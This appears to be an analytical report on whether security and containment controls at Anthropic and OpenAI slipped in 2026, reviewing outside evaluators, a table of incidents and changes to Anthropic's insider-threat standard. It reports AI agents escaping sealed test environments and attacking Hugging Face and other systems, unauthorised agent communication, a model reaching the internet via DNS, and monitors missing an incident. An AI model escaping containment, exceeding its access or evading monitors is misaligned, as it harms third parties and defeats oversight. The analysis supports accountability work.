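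Evaluators have asked for firmer terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Reuters, METR proposed the day before Anthropic's announcement that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

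Money is less of a problem for METR than for the auditors in Gujarat. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs developers to grant it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

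### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Days after Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, OpenAI did the same. OpenAI says developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that assessors should control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It redacts confidential information from reports but doesn't seek to approve their full text, and it lets assessors say whether it made major redactions.

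In the summer of 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a fuller set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. An auditor limited to two days might have left without noticing that anything was missing.

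METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. As far as the published account shows, their dependence on future invitations had this effect without any threat from OpenAI.

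In October, one employee from each group spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned models and found several new vulnerabilities. This exercise, like the similar one at Anthropic, tested a control in use, but not the main defences against weight theft.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord but do not appear to have matched the promise of embedded evaluators. Google and Meta have taken part in METR's pilot risk assessments, and xAI has given METR access to its models. Under the accord, all three have promised the public an external audit or evaluation, but they can decide who does it, when, and whether it covers the model weights.

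## Have controls at frontier AI developers slipped, and who noticed?

Several controls at Anthropic and OpenAI failed in 2026. Few of the failures clearly count as relapses, because outsiders rarely know whether a control had worked before it failed. The table gives the most likely explanation for each case and includes one change Anthropic made to its security standard in 2025.

| Case | Most likely explanation | Who noticed |
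|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised people used Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor, April 2026 | A control that never fully worked | Apparently the press |
| Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' chats, May 2025 to April 2026 | A control that never worked on those chats | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Anthropic's cyber tests had open internet access, in incidents from January 2026 onwards | A control that never worked in those tests | Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure |
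| Anthropic's checks on training tasks fell behind, spring 2026 | Close to a relapse, though not strictly of a security control | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, July 2026 | A stronger attacker, and warning signs that staff missed | Hugging Face disclosed it first |
| An OpenAI model reached the internet, September 2026 | An unfinished repair, or possibly a relapse | OpenAI's monitoring system |
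| Anthropic stopped counting sophisticated insiders under ASL-3, May 2025 | A lowered standard | Anthropic published the change |

Outside auditors discovered none of these. That isn't evidence that audits don't work, because hardly anyone outside the companies was testing these controls.

### Two gaps involving contractors

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release because of its hacking abilities, according to The Next Web. Selected partners could use it for defensive work. An unauthorized group soon gained access. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company.

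The group had reportedly used the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment. It later reported revoking the access, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California state bulletin. Revoking access was possible because the group was using the model on someone else's servers, and would not have worked if the group had stolen a copy of the weights.

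If the group got in when the model was released, the control never worked, so this was probably not a relapse. Checking for vendor accounts still open after their contracts ended would have missed the problem, because the contractor was still working with Anthropic. A better test would have been to ask a contractor with ordinary access to try to reach a model their job didn't require.

Another gap lasted much longer. Anthropic runs automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first deployed models with them in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. An auditor who tested the public product could have found the filters working. To find the gap, the auditor would have needed a list of every way people reached the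 models.

Anthropic disclosed this gap in its August risk report. That suggests regular reports can reveal lapses, although this one came out about four months after the gap had closed.

Anthropic also accidentally exposed internal files and source code that spring. This was a relapse only if the company once had a check that caught such mistakes.

### One layer of defence

In July Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A partner had built the test environments, which were supposed to have no internet access but did. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had needed others, such as a process for checking that an environment was sealed and monitoring that could stop a test in progress.

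Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but for most only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

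The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and led Anthropic to disclose three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. METR didn't find this incident, but Anthropic might not have looked again if it hadn't been preparing records for an outsider. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

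All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. They are probably better described as one undetected fault than as relapses, because nobody is known to have repaired the environments between incidents.

Anthropic now wants every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation. Partners should also first have the model try to escape under close supervision. These checks suit the problem much better than a yearly audit would, because someone can misconfigure a new environment the day after the auditors leave. But the partners do the checking themselves, so somebody still needs to test whether they follow the practices Anthropic has asked them to commit to.

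### Anthropic's spring clean

Anthropic had started a much larger repair in early April, before it knew about any of these incidents. It reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

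Anthropic said its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because well-resourced attackers would want Mythos and its own staff were using far more AI agents. It did not say it was recovering from neglect. On its account, the old controls may have worked as well as ever but were no longer enough.

Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. That is better than treating a repair as finished because a manager says so. It also resembles the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos, where a burst of effort ended when people went back to their main jobs. It matters more whether the controls still meet those criteria a year later. Blocking traffic by default should help, since a new server starts out closed even if nobody remembers the rule. The number of accounts could more easily rise again, and Anthropic's post doesn't give the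 number before or after the work.

The effort also did not cover evaluations, especially those run by partners. While Anthropic was strengthening its own systems, its models were attacking third parties from another organization's systems.

The closest thing to a relapse in Anthropic's account involves the automatically graded tasks it uses to train models. Staff check these tasks for flaws that would reward a model for cheating, but by spring 2026 they were producing tasks faster than they could vet them. Anthropic froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks, and required every repaired task to be certified again. Reviewers still later dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. These checks protect the quality of training rather than guard against theft or misuse, but a growing workload and reviewers who dismiss warnings could easily weaken checks on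 access requests too.

### Did OpenAI's repairs hold?

In July, OpenAI failed to contain its own models, which its defences had not been built to stop. The models used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment, then broke into Hugging Face. Casar noted that an OpenAI team had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but the concern went no further. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI accepted that some signals could have prompted an earlier response.

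OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the repairs on 18 August. The company had strengthened isolation, reduced standing privileges and designed its network so that a single compromised task or service would not by itself give internet access. It also set a rule that staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm.

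Thirty-three days later, on 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in OpenAI's DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If the misconfiguration already existed in August, OpenAI had not finished the repair, whereas a later one would mean the control had slipped back. An unfinished repair seems somewhat more likely, because OpenAI was still moving work into its new environments in August. Checking when the setting last changed could settle the question.

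Detection worked much better than containment. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Stopping the model may have taken longer. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested this claim. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, since staff can start reviewing an alert long before they stop a run. If the claim is true and the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took about four times as long as the rule allowed.

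A two-hour delay would matter more if a model were copying out weights. The reports describe this model contacting an outside chatbot, not stealing anything, and sending data out through DNS would normally be slow.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The pause was its second in three months, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room. Each research task needs the system's permission before a model can produce output, and the output ends within 35 seconds of someone ordering a stop.

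If Control Room itself fails, the models stop until it is working again. By contrast, when Equifax's traffic-inspection device failed, it let traffic through uninspected for months. A control that halts everyone's work when it breaks is unlikely to stay broken for long, but staff also have more reason to bypass it. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside the system.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before their breach of Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the repair works against that attack, which the repair's designers had already studied. Anthropic ran a similar test on its own incidents and reported that one set of monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have missed the most worrying incident because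 the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat everything as simulated.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes continuous red-teaming of the systems that contain its models. Such tests could provide measurements between audits, which are missing almost everywhere else. But OpenAI would need to repeat some of the same attacks every month to help show whether the controls had slipped. If it only used its newest models as attackers, the defences might fail more often just because the attackers had improved.

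### How Anthropic's rule on insiders changed

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, listed specific measures for ASL-3. For example, staff would access the weights through managed interfaces rather than download them, and the insider-threat programme would require controls that involved more than one person.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced much of this with the general objective of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It counted its own employees among those attackers and promised controls against "most insider risk". It excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

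The May 2025 version of Anthropic's standard left out sophisticated insiders more generally. In April, the standard would have covered a skilled engineer who planned to steal and sell the weights with no government involved, but in June it might not have, even if none of Anthropic's controls had changed.

Anthropic judged that such insiders added little risk, and a company should be able to correct a standard it thinks is poorly targeted. But it made this change in the same month it first deployed models with its bioweapon filters, so a sceptic could say that it weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

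Critics of the 2024 rewrite had already complained that a company can reinterpret an objective more easily than a list of measures. Defenders replied that a fixed list can waste effort on the wrong measures, and that the new text was clearer about which attackers it covered. That defence was reasonable in 2024 but became weaker seven months later, when Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered.

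Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies more on risk reports and on a published set of goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security among the areas where the company needs to improve quickly, and says it aims to set out a public plan for some of the company's highest-priority goals. Goals are useful for judging whether a company is building new defences, but less useful for detecting relapse, because a company can reach one goal, move on to the next and let the first slip. Anthropic's promise to report noteworthy departures from the practices in its risk reports therefore matters more here than the roadmap.

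### The companies that report more look worse

California says OpenAI told its investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public when the state sued. If so, public reports covered about a third of them at most. Losing control of an agent doesn't mean that it attacked anyone successfully. The state also claims that OpenAI refused to give details of the "full universe of incidents" (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand these problems, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

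OpenAI has a point about comparisons, because the absence of Google, Meta and xAI from the table above doesn't show that their controls held better. Those companies may have had fewer failures, looked less hard for them or published less about them.

Incident counts for a single company over time can also be misleading. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it found more transcripts to search, not because its security had got worse. If regulators or journalists punish companies for every incident they disclose, companies will have less reason to run such searches. Overseers could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to search the same kinds of records and report the results the same way.

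### What outsiders still can't measure

In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors of its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes work on alignment and monitoring. Apollo, for example, will study whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers. If these groups repeat their tests, outsiders may learn whether the monitoring keeps working. But none of the work described tests the controls that protect model weights from theft, and that isn't the main task of METR's team inside Anthropic either.

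To measure how often repaired controls on model weights fail again, outsiders would need two published tests of the same controls at the same developer. None of the assessments at Anthropic or OpenAI described so far provides even one such test, so nobody can yet calculate that rate from public information.

The companies may know more than they publish. Anthropic's 2024 standard called for regular independent testing by expert attackers and an audit of whether a sample of controls worked in practice. The results were to go to management, who could use them to make repairs, but outsiders would not learn whether the same weakness had come back.

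A developer could publish some useful figures without helping an attacker. For example, Anthropic could state how many accounts had standing access to its weights when its engineers finished the hardening in early summer, and publish an updated count a year later.
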